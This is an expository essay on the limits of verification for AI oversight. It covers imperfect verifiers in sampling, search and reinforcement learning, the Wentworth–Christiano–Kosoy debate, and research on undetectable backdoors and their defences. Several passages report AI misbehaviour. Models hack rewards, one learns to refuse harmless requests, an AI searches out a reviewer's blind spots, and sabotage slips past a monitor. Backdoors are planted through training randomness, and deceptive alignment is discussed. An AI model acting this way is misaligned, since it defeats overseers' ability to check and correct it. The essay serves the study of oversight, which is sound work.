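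Since the programmer does not know how many witnesses there are, they try every j from 1 to 100 and ask about all 100 bits each time. That makes 10,000 questions. The programmer then checks each candidate witness. The random hash function spreads the questions out, so the decider's rare errors cannot all fall on the questions the programmer asks. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, the decider must fail on fewer than 1/m² of the instances when witnesses have m bits, which is one in 10,000 here.

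The decider in this method works on questions about hashed witnesses, which is a different problem from the original one, so the theorem is about NP as a whole. If every NP problem is easy to decide on most uniformly random inputs, then solutions to every NP problem are also easy to find on most such inputs. A good average-case decider for only one problem may still not help find that problem's solutions.

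Some problems let a searcher keep the questions typical without hashing. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) concerns several large collections of random vectors where someone has hidden a matching set, one vector in each collection. The searcher can replace half of one collection with fresh random vectors and ask whether the instance still contains a hidden set. Whether or not it does, the new instance looks like the ones the decider was designed for. With two collections of a million vectors each, the searcher can find the hidden pair in 40 such questions. If the decider is wrong once in 1,000 times, the search has at least a 96% chance of success.

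*Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) shows that using a decider to find the answer to a typical question can take far more data than deciding does. The task is to recover n secret bits from many outputs, each of which depends on only a few of those bits. A decider that does slightly better than chance at telling such outputs from random ones can be used to recover the secret some of the time. This multiplies the number of outputs needed by a factor proportional to (n/ε)², ignoring logarithms, where ε is the decider's advantage over chance. For 1,000 secret bits and an advantage of 0.01, (n/ε)² is ten billion.

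A human reviewer may be in a similar position to an average-case decider, though this is only an analogy because the theorems are about programs and precisely defined distributions. Someone who has judged thousands of finished reports knows what good and bad finished reports look like. In a search, they would instead have to judge an opening paragraph, or 50 versions of a report that differ in one assumption, and their record would not show whether they could. Their errors might also be concentrated among nearly right answers, where a successful search ends up. Hashing would not help, because no reviewer could say whether there is a good report whose hash starts with ten zeros.

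### Verifiers that judge only finished answers

Even an unreliable decider gives information about many possible answers at once, but a verifier that can only accept or reject a finished answer rules out just one with each rejection. Cryptographers rely on this when they use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A verifier can test a proposed input by running the function and comparing the result with the given output, but a wrong guess gives no useful hint about the right one.

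Knowing how far a wrong answer misses does not always help in finding a right one. The product 2 × 45 is 90, only one short of 91, yet neither 2 nor 45 is a factor of 91. Similarly, a clerk can count the clashes in an exam timetable, but getting from one clash to none may require moving almost every exam.

A decider also does not automatically make up for what such a verifier cannot do. Bellare and Goldwasser report Selman's proof that if P ≠ NP, some problem in NP has a kind of witness that nobody can build bit by bit in the usual way, because even with an oracle for whether a witness exists, no polynomial-time method can always tell whether a given beginning extends to a complete witness. Selman's result needs a weaker assumption than Bellare and Goldwasser's theorem, but it proves less, because another kind of witness for the same problem might be easy to find.

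A verifier that can compare two finished answers gives a searcher somewhat more help. In the travelling salesman problem, anyone can tell which of two tours is shorter by adding up the distances. A searcher could start with any tour, make small changes, keep those that shorten it, and stop when no small change does. This always ends, because there are only finitely many tours. But for one common kind of small change, Beame and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that would reach such a stopping point. The tour found there may also be much longer than the shortest one.

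An overseer with a verifier of this kind needs a generator that can produce good answers without step-by-step guidance. If the generator can't, the verifier will keep rejecting its answers without indicating how to improve them.

A reviewer's record on ordinary submissions therefore doesn't show whether they are equally reliable on fragments, near-misses and altered versions of the task. If they are, someone could probably use their judgements to build an answer, given enough time. If they aren't, the gap between judging and producing may be real, but an AI system that searches for answers the reviewer will approve could find the cases where the reviewer is unreliable. The second question for any oversight task is therefore whether the verifier stays reliable on the cases a search would produce. An overseer can test this by giving the reviewer such cases with known answers.

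## Building a generator from a verifier that makes mistakes

Engineers build generators from unreliable verifiers in three ways. They sample many complete answers and submit one that the verifier accepts, use the verifier to guide generation step by step, or train the generator on the verifier's outputs. An error rate that is harmless in one of these uses can make another fail.

### Sampling many answers and keeping one

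Suppose a generator gets a task right with probability p. The verifier accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so f is its false positive rate. Of all the answers generated, a share pt are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If p = 1%, t = 95% and f = 5%, then 100 of every 10,000 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 95 of the 590 accepted answers, about 16%, are right. The table gives this share for other generators and false positive rates, with t still at 95%.

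| Generator's success rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 30% | 89% | 98% | over 99% |

When right answers are rare, f matters far more than t. A verifier that accepted every right answer would raise the 16% only to 17%. The harder the task is for the generator, the lower f must be for the verifier to be useful.

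Drawing more samples does not overcome this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of submitting a right answer when the system picks at random among the accepted ones. This equals the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that at least one of the N samples passes. In the example, it is 7% for 10 samples and 16% for 100 or even a million. Coverage, the chance that at least one sampled answer is correct, rises from 10% for 10 samples to 63% for 100 and 99% for 500, but this verifier can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones it also accepts.

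*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, such as proof checkers, with verifiers that sometimes do, such as unit tests (which run a program on chosen inputs) and language models acting as judges. With a proof checker, one can keep sampling until an answer passes. With the other kind, some wrong answers also pass, and extra computing power cannot separate them from the right ones.

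Iyengar gives an empirical example from MATH, a set of competition problems, using thousands of answers per problem from a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, reached 98%, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43% of problems.

Coverage can rise more slowly than a single value of p suggests. On average, the same model solved a MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model often helps less than expected, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Of the 500 software issues in a standard test for coding agents, 26 remained unsolved after 175 systems had attempted them.

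False positives do little harm when the generator makes only a few attempts. Iyengar proves that they reduce the chance of success by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that has the same t and no false positives. With f = 0.1% and ten samples, that is at most one percentage point. Rejecting right answers matters more, because the generator may not produce another. When a coding agent made a single attempt at each issue, its success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% if it submitted only the patches that a language-model verifier favoured.

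An overseer who has measured f on one generator cannot assume that f will be the same for another. Iyengar compared 17 models on short Python tasks, using the original tests as the verifier and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The false positive rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Presumably the stronger model's wrong programs were closer to being right. Verifiers that give scores had a similar problem, but it disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the pass mark for each generator, which can't be done with a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests.

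Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Eight language-model judges examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added up to 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. According to Iyengar, when there are many samples, extra votes lower the success rate if they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

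### Steering an answer step by step

With a perfect prefix verifier, a generator could reach a right answer one step at a time without backtracking. Real verifiers sometimes approve a step that can't lead to a right answer. If each step is right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the answer, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is below 1%.

Suppose three verifiers take a majority vote on every step, each with a 1% chance of error. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of steps, and all 100 steps go right about 97% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, voting doesn't help and the figure stays at 37%. The judges of MATH answers were closer to the second case.

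The generator can also revise its earlier output when the verifier rejects it. Botta and colleagues tested this on strings of 32 round and square brackets, where `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. They trained a small language model mostly on round brackets, then had it complete strings that began with unusually many square ones. Their verifier was a single layer of 1,024 weights that took the model's internal representation of the string as input. They trained it on 882 strings, half of which contained one of the model's mistakes, and it classified about 93% of held-out strings correctly. Whenever the verifier rejected a string, the program erased the last few tokens, replaced them with the model's most likely choices and continued generating.

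Without help, the model correctly completed 33% of the beginnings where it had gone wrong before. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, it completed 92%. A single backtrack at the known point of error raised the 33% to 37% if it erased one token, and to 79% if it erased eight. Botta and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar beginnings cause many of the mistakes. If so, redoing only the last token leaves the cause in place. The gains were smaller on 10,000 new beginnings, where errors fell from 240 to 179 when the model sampled only from likely tokens, and from 462 to 200 when it sampled freely.

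CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, then wrote test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. Without a verifier, 66% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct. Backtracking with a trained verifier raised this to 71%. An error-free verifier built from hand-written rules reached only 72%, so the generator was now the main limit. The program could backtrack only four times per answer, so it did better when it backtracked only on text the verifier was very confident was wrong.

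These experiments show that backtracking can help, but not how large an error it can tolerate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that give a score instead of a yes or no. For a task with right and wrong answers, the ideal score for an unfinished answer is the chance that the generator would complete it correctly on its own. In one example, the right answers are the strings of a's and b's with no c, and the verifier slightly overrates every string that ends in a. A generator that follows the scores without backtracking picks the letter a slightly too often at every position. The finished strings then drift from the intended distribution by an amount that grows with the error times the square root of the length, so an error of 10% becomes serious at around 100 letters.

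In a second example, the verifier's scores lag by one step. They are useless for choosing the next token and show only whether the previous one was good, which helps only if the generator can erase that token.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, adds a token or erases the last one at random, with odds that depend on the scores. It extends Sinclair and Jerrum's 1989 method for self-reducible problems such as satisfiability, where rough counts of the solutions are used to draw solutions at random. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that every score is within a fixed factor of the ideal one and that finished answers can be checked exactly. They prove that VGB then produces right answers with almost exactly the intended probabilities, and that its running time grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length instead of exponentially. In their experiments, VGB generally stayed closer to the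 intended distribution than generation without backtracking, but mostly needed more computation.

The theorem allows the verifier to misjudge how promising an unfinished answer is by up to a fixed factor. It doesn't cover a verifier that scores a dead end above zero, because a dead end's ideal score is zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. Another theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the errors are small on average over the beginnings of good answers. But if the errors are small only on average over the generator's ordinary output, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, even one that can backtrack, can give a useful guarantee.

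Many searches cannot return to a partial solution they have discarded. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps, the verifier ranks the resulting partial solutions, and the program keeps only the top few. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with sampling the same number of complete solutions independently, measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct. On school-level word problems, search was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. On MATH, with a verifier trained to predict whether an unfinished solution would end in the right answer, sampling caught up at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32.

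In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generator had proposed steps that could have led to the right answer, but the verifier ranked them too low to be kept. Generating more candidates at each step could make the results worse. The verifier did the most harm on difficult problems, where people would most want its help. With 32 solutions per problem, the search was 3 points behind sampling on the easiest level of MATH and 24 points behind on the hardest. The latter gap grew to 33 points when the training problems included none from the hardest level. Sampling's lead is in coverage, though, so someone still has to recognise the right solution among the 32.

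When a verifier wrongly rejects a good step, the generator usually just has to try again, provided that the search keeps asking for new proposals. Wrongly accepting a bad step is worse, because the step becomes part of the answer. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this difference. A reliable verifier of steps lets a generator finish a long answer even if it rarely proposes a right next step, as with the combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. If no proposal passes after many attempts, the system answers "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong answer depends on how often the verifier accepts bad steps. Rejecting good steps mainly leads to more "I don't know" answers.

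A verifier that must never accept a bad step can be very slow to learn. Suppose it has to find the right rule for judging steps among 1,024 candidates, and someone corrects it after each mistake. If it follows the majority of the rules that still fit, it makes at most ten mistakes. If it may never accept a bad step, it has to reject any step that even one remaining rule forbids, and for some sets of rules it may reject 1,023 good steps before it finds the right rule. For one such set, a verifier allowed to accept a single bad step makes at most one mistake in total.

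The verifier also needs training on searches guided by its own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a good step, and then often proposes a particular bad step. Recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier never include this situation, so a verifier trained only on them can accept the bad step. Training the verifier on its own searches provides the missing examples.

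People may find it easier to check a complete solution than a fragment. *Verify to Amplify* gives a condition under which a verifier of complete reasoning traces can also judge unfinished ones. The verifier must report where the first mistake is, and there must be a step that every verifier under consideration would reject after any correct beginning, such as "2 + 2 = 5" in an arithmetic proof. To test an unfinished trace, the programmer fills the remaining places with that step. The real steps are correct exactly when the verifier reports that the first mistake is in the filler. This wouldn't work with a verifier that only accepted or rejected whole traces, because it would reject every trace with filler in it.

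Balcan and colleagues call the result a prefix verifier, but it certifies only that the answer has no mistakes so far, not that it can still be completed. Their method for improving a generator assumes that the generator has a reasonable chance of continuing correctly from any correct beginning. For that to hold, a step must count as correct only if it is valid and makes progress.

### Training on the verifier's verdicts

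Sampling and search need the verifier for every new answer, while training uses its verdicts to change the generator. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the generator writes a group of answers to each problem and the verifier scores them. An update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

This requires some initial successes. If every answer in the group is wrong and scores zero, none is above the average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scores then contribute nothing to the update. With eight answers per group, every answer is wrong 92% of the time if the success rate is 1%, and 99.9% of the time if it is one in 10,000.

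Those figures assume the verifier makes no mistakes. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, about a third of the groups will contain at least one accepted answer even on a problem the model cannot solve, and every reward on that problem will reinforce a wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about whether such training adds ability or mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang and Block, 2024) calls the second effect sharpening. It analyses models that act as their own verifiers, so training cannot add any information. Training can still reduce the number of answers the model needs to generate, because a single answer from the sharpened model may be as good as the best of many from the original.

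Cai and colleagues looked for new ability by measuring coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning made a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowered coverage by half a percentage point on average. They then ran three rounds of adding a teacher model's worked solutions for 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, followed by more reinforcement learning. Coverage rose to 9.8 points above the original models' level. The teacher supplied successes that the models had not found alone, and the verifier's rewards made them more frequent.

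Other experiments show that sharpening can do more than make a model repeat the answers it already gives most often. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but raised the success rate to 18.4%. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%.

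Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that makes the original model favour the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability. This did not consistently improve results on AIME, so training had taught the model a few decisions that it would not have made by favouring its most probable answers more strongly. Training also had a drawback, since over 256 attempts the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%.

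Improving a model's accuracy on single steps can make a long task possible. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five about once in 412 attempts. At 70% per step, it completes them about once in six. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with invented algebraic systems that could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on expressions with two to five operations. The success rate on longer expressions closely followed the product of the rates for the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training raised the average success rate but made the models worse at some problems.

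Whether such an improvement counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the model is allowed. For oversight, it matters more that a reliable verifier can make rare successes common. If a model occasionally succeeds at a task, or at each step of it, training may narrow the gap between what people can check and what the model can produce. Training has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds, so someone must first supply examples or easier problems.

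### How optimisation selects for the verifier's errors

Two verifiers with the same false positive rate can have opposite effects on training. In the earlier example, the generator is right 1% of the time and the verifier has t = 95% and f = 5%. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by its chance of passing, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

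If every wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing each time, repeated rounds remove almost all the errors. The share of the generator's answers that are right is 16% after one round, 78% after two and 99% after three. If instead one wrong answer in 20 always passes and the others never do, the share is again 16% after one round, but further rounds do not help, and by the third it has fallen to 15%. The verifier's false positive rate has risen from 5% to 100%, because the only wrong answers the trained generator still gives are ones that always pass.

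Picking the highest-scoring of many answers works similarly. With more samples, the chosen answer tends to have a higher score, so the result depends on whether the answers with the very highest scores are right. Iyengar tested a score that combined many automatic verifiers. On MATH problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than relying on a single call to one judge.

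In real training, the reward can rise while the work hardly improves or gets worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Other models learned to refuse harmless requests because the reward penalized needless refusals less than other mistakes.

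This problem is hardest to avoid in tasks that have no exact check, such as writing stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria for good work. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the trained model's stories were not consistently better than the original model's when a stronger model compared them.

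Their alternative uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. It compares two stories at a time on one criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The model can therefore learn from a group of stories even if all of them are poor. Every 100 training steps, the method adds a new criterion to the rubric and gives it half the total weight, which changes the target before the model can adapt too closely to the judge's mistakes about the old one. Models trained this way won about 75% of comparisons with the original after 1,300 steps, while those trained on a fixed rubric levelled off between 55% and 65%. In a human evaluation, the new method's stories beat the original model's 70.5% of the time. Scores on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, also improved, by 14.6% on the full set.

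The human evaluation is good evidence that a model can learn from judgements no better than its own. It doesn't show that the judge's errors stopped growing, since readers compared the trained model's stories only with the untrained model's. A criterion that the judge consistently misapplies would still reward the wrong stories, even if it was added to the rubric late.

A verifier's score on a standard test may be a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 analysis of imperfect rewards, reports that accuracy on a widely used benchmark predicted the trained model's performance much less well than accuracy on examples from the training problems did. Some errors do no harm because the generator never produces the answers that the verifier would misjudge. Other errors are rare at first but become common because the generator learns to produce the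 answers that trigger them.

An overseer can look for these errors by letting the generator search for longer and longer against the verifier and, at each stage, rechecking a sample of the accepted answers with a slower but more reliable method. If the share of wrong answers in the sample rises, the extra search is finding the verifier's mistakes faster than it finds good work. The third question for any oversight task is how the verifier's errors grow as the generator searches for longer.

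## When producing an answer is easier than checking it

Some answers are easier to produce than to check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), a post that began a long argument about AI oversight. Anyone who can write a little code can write a program that halts, meaning it finishes instead of running forever, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it halts.

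The proof goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a program H always correctly predicted whether a program halts or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

Wentworth thinks people get from P versus NP the idea that checking is easier than producing, and overlook that NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore show at most that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy, which Wentworth finds much less impressive.

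### The exchange between Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied that the intuition comes from everyday life, where people can tell whether software is useful to them more easily than they can write it. He also gave a physical version of the halting example. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a worker can make one twelve inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, they can send back a puzzling program and ask for one that obviously halts.

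This reply works completely for halting. The customer can insist on programs without recursion in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions. All such programs halt, and the customer can recognise them with a simple check of the code, so the false positive rate is zero. But the customer also rejects many programs that do halt.

Wentworth answered that the main difficulty was that a verifier has to be right about every input, even when an adversary may be choosing the inputs, rather than borderline cases. The adversary would look for work that seems plainly correct but isn't, so the customer would never think of sending it back. He thought everyday examples were misleading because people mostly outsource work that is easy to check, and reviewers don't have to catch everything. He wrote that if missing an error in a paper carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent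 to review one. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write a paper either if making an error carried the same penalty. He added that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

Whether a meaningful chance is enough depends on how much harm a single failure would do. Suppose an overseer catches 30% of attempts at sabotage. A system that makes ten attempts has only about a 3% chance of escaping detection every time, so the overseer will probably learn that the system is untrustworthy. But the first attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding, so the overseer offers little protection if one success does irreversible harm.

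Christiano accepted that attackers have an advantage, since they can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while defenders have to look everywhere. Like Leike, he answered that AI systems can help with the search, because people can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out. He asked for a counterexample in the form of software with a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm even after someone has identified it.

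Wentworth replied that he would not expect to notice such cases even if they were common, because any given case would be hard to prove. Christiano thought people could look for milder cases, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, people can also settle a dispute without following the argument, because whoever claims to have found a vulnerability can carry out the attack.

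This is a good answer for software, but not for work that nobody can test as directly. If two researchers disagree about whether a safety argument has a gap, there may be no attack they can run to settle it. So, as Wentworth says, the lack of known counterexamples in software is weak evidence about safety arguments.

Another participant pointed out that people can fix every flaw an AI system reports and still not know whether it has missed or withheld one. Leike's bug-finding assistant has the same limitation.

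Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected to the example itself. She pointed out that P and NP classify yes-or-no problems, and that the same problem can have many proof systems, which are sets of rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it. Suppose an algorithm A finds a proof whenever one exists. We can then define a new proof system in which the proof is blank and the verifier checks it by running A. Checking is therefore never harder than generating for a fixed problem if we are free to choose the proof system.

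The argument is correct, but it helps an overseer very little. The verifier in the new system repeats all the generator's work, so it must have A and the resources to run it. The argument also does not refute the halting example, because A has to answer a question about a program someone else chose, whereas Wentworth's programmer chooses the program. Kosoy herself called this part trivial and wrote that the substantial claim is that for some problems checking is feasible in some proof system while generating is infeasible in all of them.

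In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that his underlying disagreement with Christiano was about whether checking is generally "easy", which would make delegation viable. This is a stronger claim than that checking is easier than producing. If a task takes a thousand hours to do and five hundred to check, an overseer with only ten hours can't finish checking it, even though checking takes half as long as doing the task.

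### Producing one member of a set and judging any member

Much of the dispute comes from comparing tasks that provide different inputs. In the exam timetable problem, the generator and the verifier both work from the same school's lists. In the halting example, the generator is given no input and can produce any program that halts, so it will naturally pick one it understands, while the verifier has to judge whatever program it is given.

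One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a simpler example, numbers with exactly two prime factors. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, but nobody has published a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking takes one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

In *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) work out how producing members of a set relates to checking whether something is a member. They study software testing in which programmers run a program on many random inputs of the right kind, such as random C programs for a compiler. They call a set generable if some randomised program outputs only members of the set and has a nonzero chance of outputting each one.

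By this standard, the set of halting programs is generable. A generator can pick a random program and a random number k, then run the program for k steps. If the program halts by then, the generator outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs a fixed program known to halt. Every halting program stops after some number of steps, so the generator can output any of them. No finite run can show that a program will run forever, and Yu and colleagues prove that no generator can cover all the programs that never halt.

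With a polynomial limit on running time, producing and judging can each be easy or hard:

| Set | Producing members, with a chance for every one | Judging any candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable formulas | easy | hard unless P = NP |
| Unsatisfiable formulas | hard unless they all have short, quickly checkable proofs | hard unless P = NP |
| Pairs of inputs with the same hash | hard for some hash functions, if collision-resistant ones exist | easy |
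| Networks with a route between two marked points | easy | easy |

A hash function is collision-resistant if no efficient method can find two inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs.

The main theorem is that a set has an efficient generator exactly when it has an efficient verifier with two further procedures. One samples certificates, also called witnesses. The other takes a certificate and returns a random member of the set from those the certificate certifies. For example, one can write a satisfiable formula by first picking the assignment x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, and then writing only conditions that it meets, such as (x1 or x2 or not x3). This guarantees that the formula has a solution without the writer having to search for one.

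In the other direction, Yu and colleagues show that the coin tosses used by any efficient generator can serve as a certificate for its answer, because a verifier can rerun the generator with the same tosses and compare the output. This seems to favour Christiano's customer, who can refuse any work that comes without such evidence.

But the rerun shows only that the generator produced the answer. This proves the answer correct only if someone has already proved that the generator never outputs a wrong one. That is easy to prove for the formula writer, because every condition is true under the chosen assignment. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, so rerunning it with the same random seed would show only that the model wrote the text.

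We also can't infer much about typical output from the fact that a set can be generated in this sense. Yu and colleagues prove that any set in NP can be generated if we can quickly produce one default member of each length. The generator guesses a candidate and a witness at random, outputs the candidate if the witness is valid, and otherwise outputs the default. Every member can appear, but when random guesses rarely succeed, nearly all the output is the default.

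Checking often becomes the easier task again if the producer has to supply suitable evidence. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a precise version of the common belief that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements that someone else has supplied.

### Leike's exceptions

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike gives exceptions to the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. These exceptions show when it helps to demand evidence from the producer. For example, it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very difficult to tell whether some binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog. The producer can settle the question by handing over the decryption key, which serves as a witness.

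His other exception is a handwritten signature, which is easier to write than to authenticate. The signer has no key to give the verifier, and an expert forgery may look identical to a genuine signature. A signature is genuine only if the right person wrote it, and a verifier may not be able to tell who wrote it from the ink. Digital signatures avoid this problem because making one requires a secret number that only the signer has. Anyone can check a digital signature, but forging one is thought to be infeasible.

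Leike also warns that answers built by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, Go programs that play better than any human can lose to simple tricks. He mentions that someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who didn't know this could approve training code written by a malicious AI system.

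### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden way to make a model misbehave that only someone who knows a secret can use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on test applications. But the firm may have kept a key that shows how to alter a few minor digits of any application so that the model approves it, and could sell these alterations as a service.

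If the bank can only submit applications and see the results, the firm can put a backdoor into any model, and no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Even if the bank can inspect the whole model and its training data, for two particular training methods no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from one trained honestly. The proofs for these two methods assume that certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden group of fully interconnected nodes in a random network, are hard to solve.

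The results that allow full inspection cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar theorem for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random transformation that compresses the input, whose later layers roughly preserve distances, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner make a large change to any input while keeping the output almost the same. When the compression is strong enough, backdoored and honest networks are so statistically similar that no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

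Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find them. A network has a backdoor if its trainer knows how to produce such pairs, so the difference between backdoored and honest networks lies in how they were made.

These backdoors are not the counterexample Christiano asked for, because once someone reveals the secret, anyone can confirm the backdoor by running the network on two inputs. But his argument also needs an AI system that can point out the flaw, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that no efficient system could find the backdoor without the secret.

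ARC studies backdoors partly because they resemble deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the results are relevant to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds. The theorems concern someone who deliberately builds a model around a secret and don't show that ordinary training would produce anything similar. They apply more directly if an AI system writes the code that trains its successor, as in Leike's example.

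### What a defender can still do

Attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the data are in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a model trained to respond to a secret trigger must have learned the rule that identifies the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested two rules, each dependent on a secret, on four language models. One rule was learnable, and the attacker's and defender's success rose together. Learning the other would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, and both attacker and defender stayed at chance.

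Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender has full access to the model and already has representative examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It doesn't conflict with the undetectable backdoors, because those rely on tampering with the random numbers, which the theorem assumes hasn't happened.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues' *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers backdoors that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending against them is exactly as hard as using examples to learn the kind of function the model computes. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the functions are complex enough for their workings to be hidden. According to the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Computational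 Complexity Theory*, finding a natural class of models that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently is still an open problem.

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first looking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each result, and the user wants 37 + 48. The user picks a random number, say 70, and asks for 37 + 70, which gives 07, and 48 − 70, which gives 78, rather than 37 + 48. Adding these two results with the same program gives 85. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common answer will almost always be correct.

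The defence for models is similar. It queries the model on random, ordinary-looking inputs, where the model is usually right, and combines the results into an answer for the input of interest. An attacker therefore gains very little by corrupting the model's behaviour on that input, or even on every input close to it. Adding a little random noise to the input would not give the same protection, because all the noisy versions could fall in the corrupted region.

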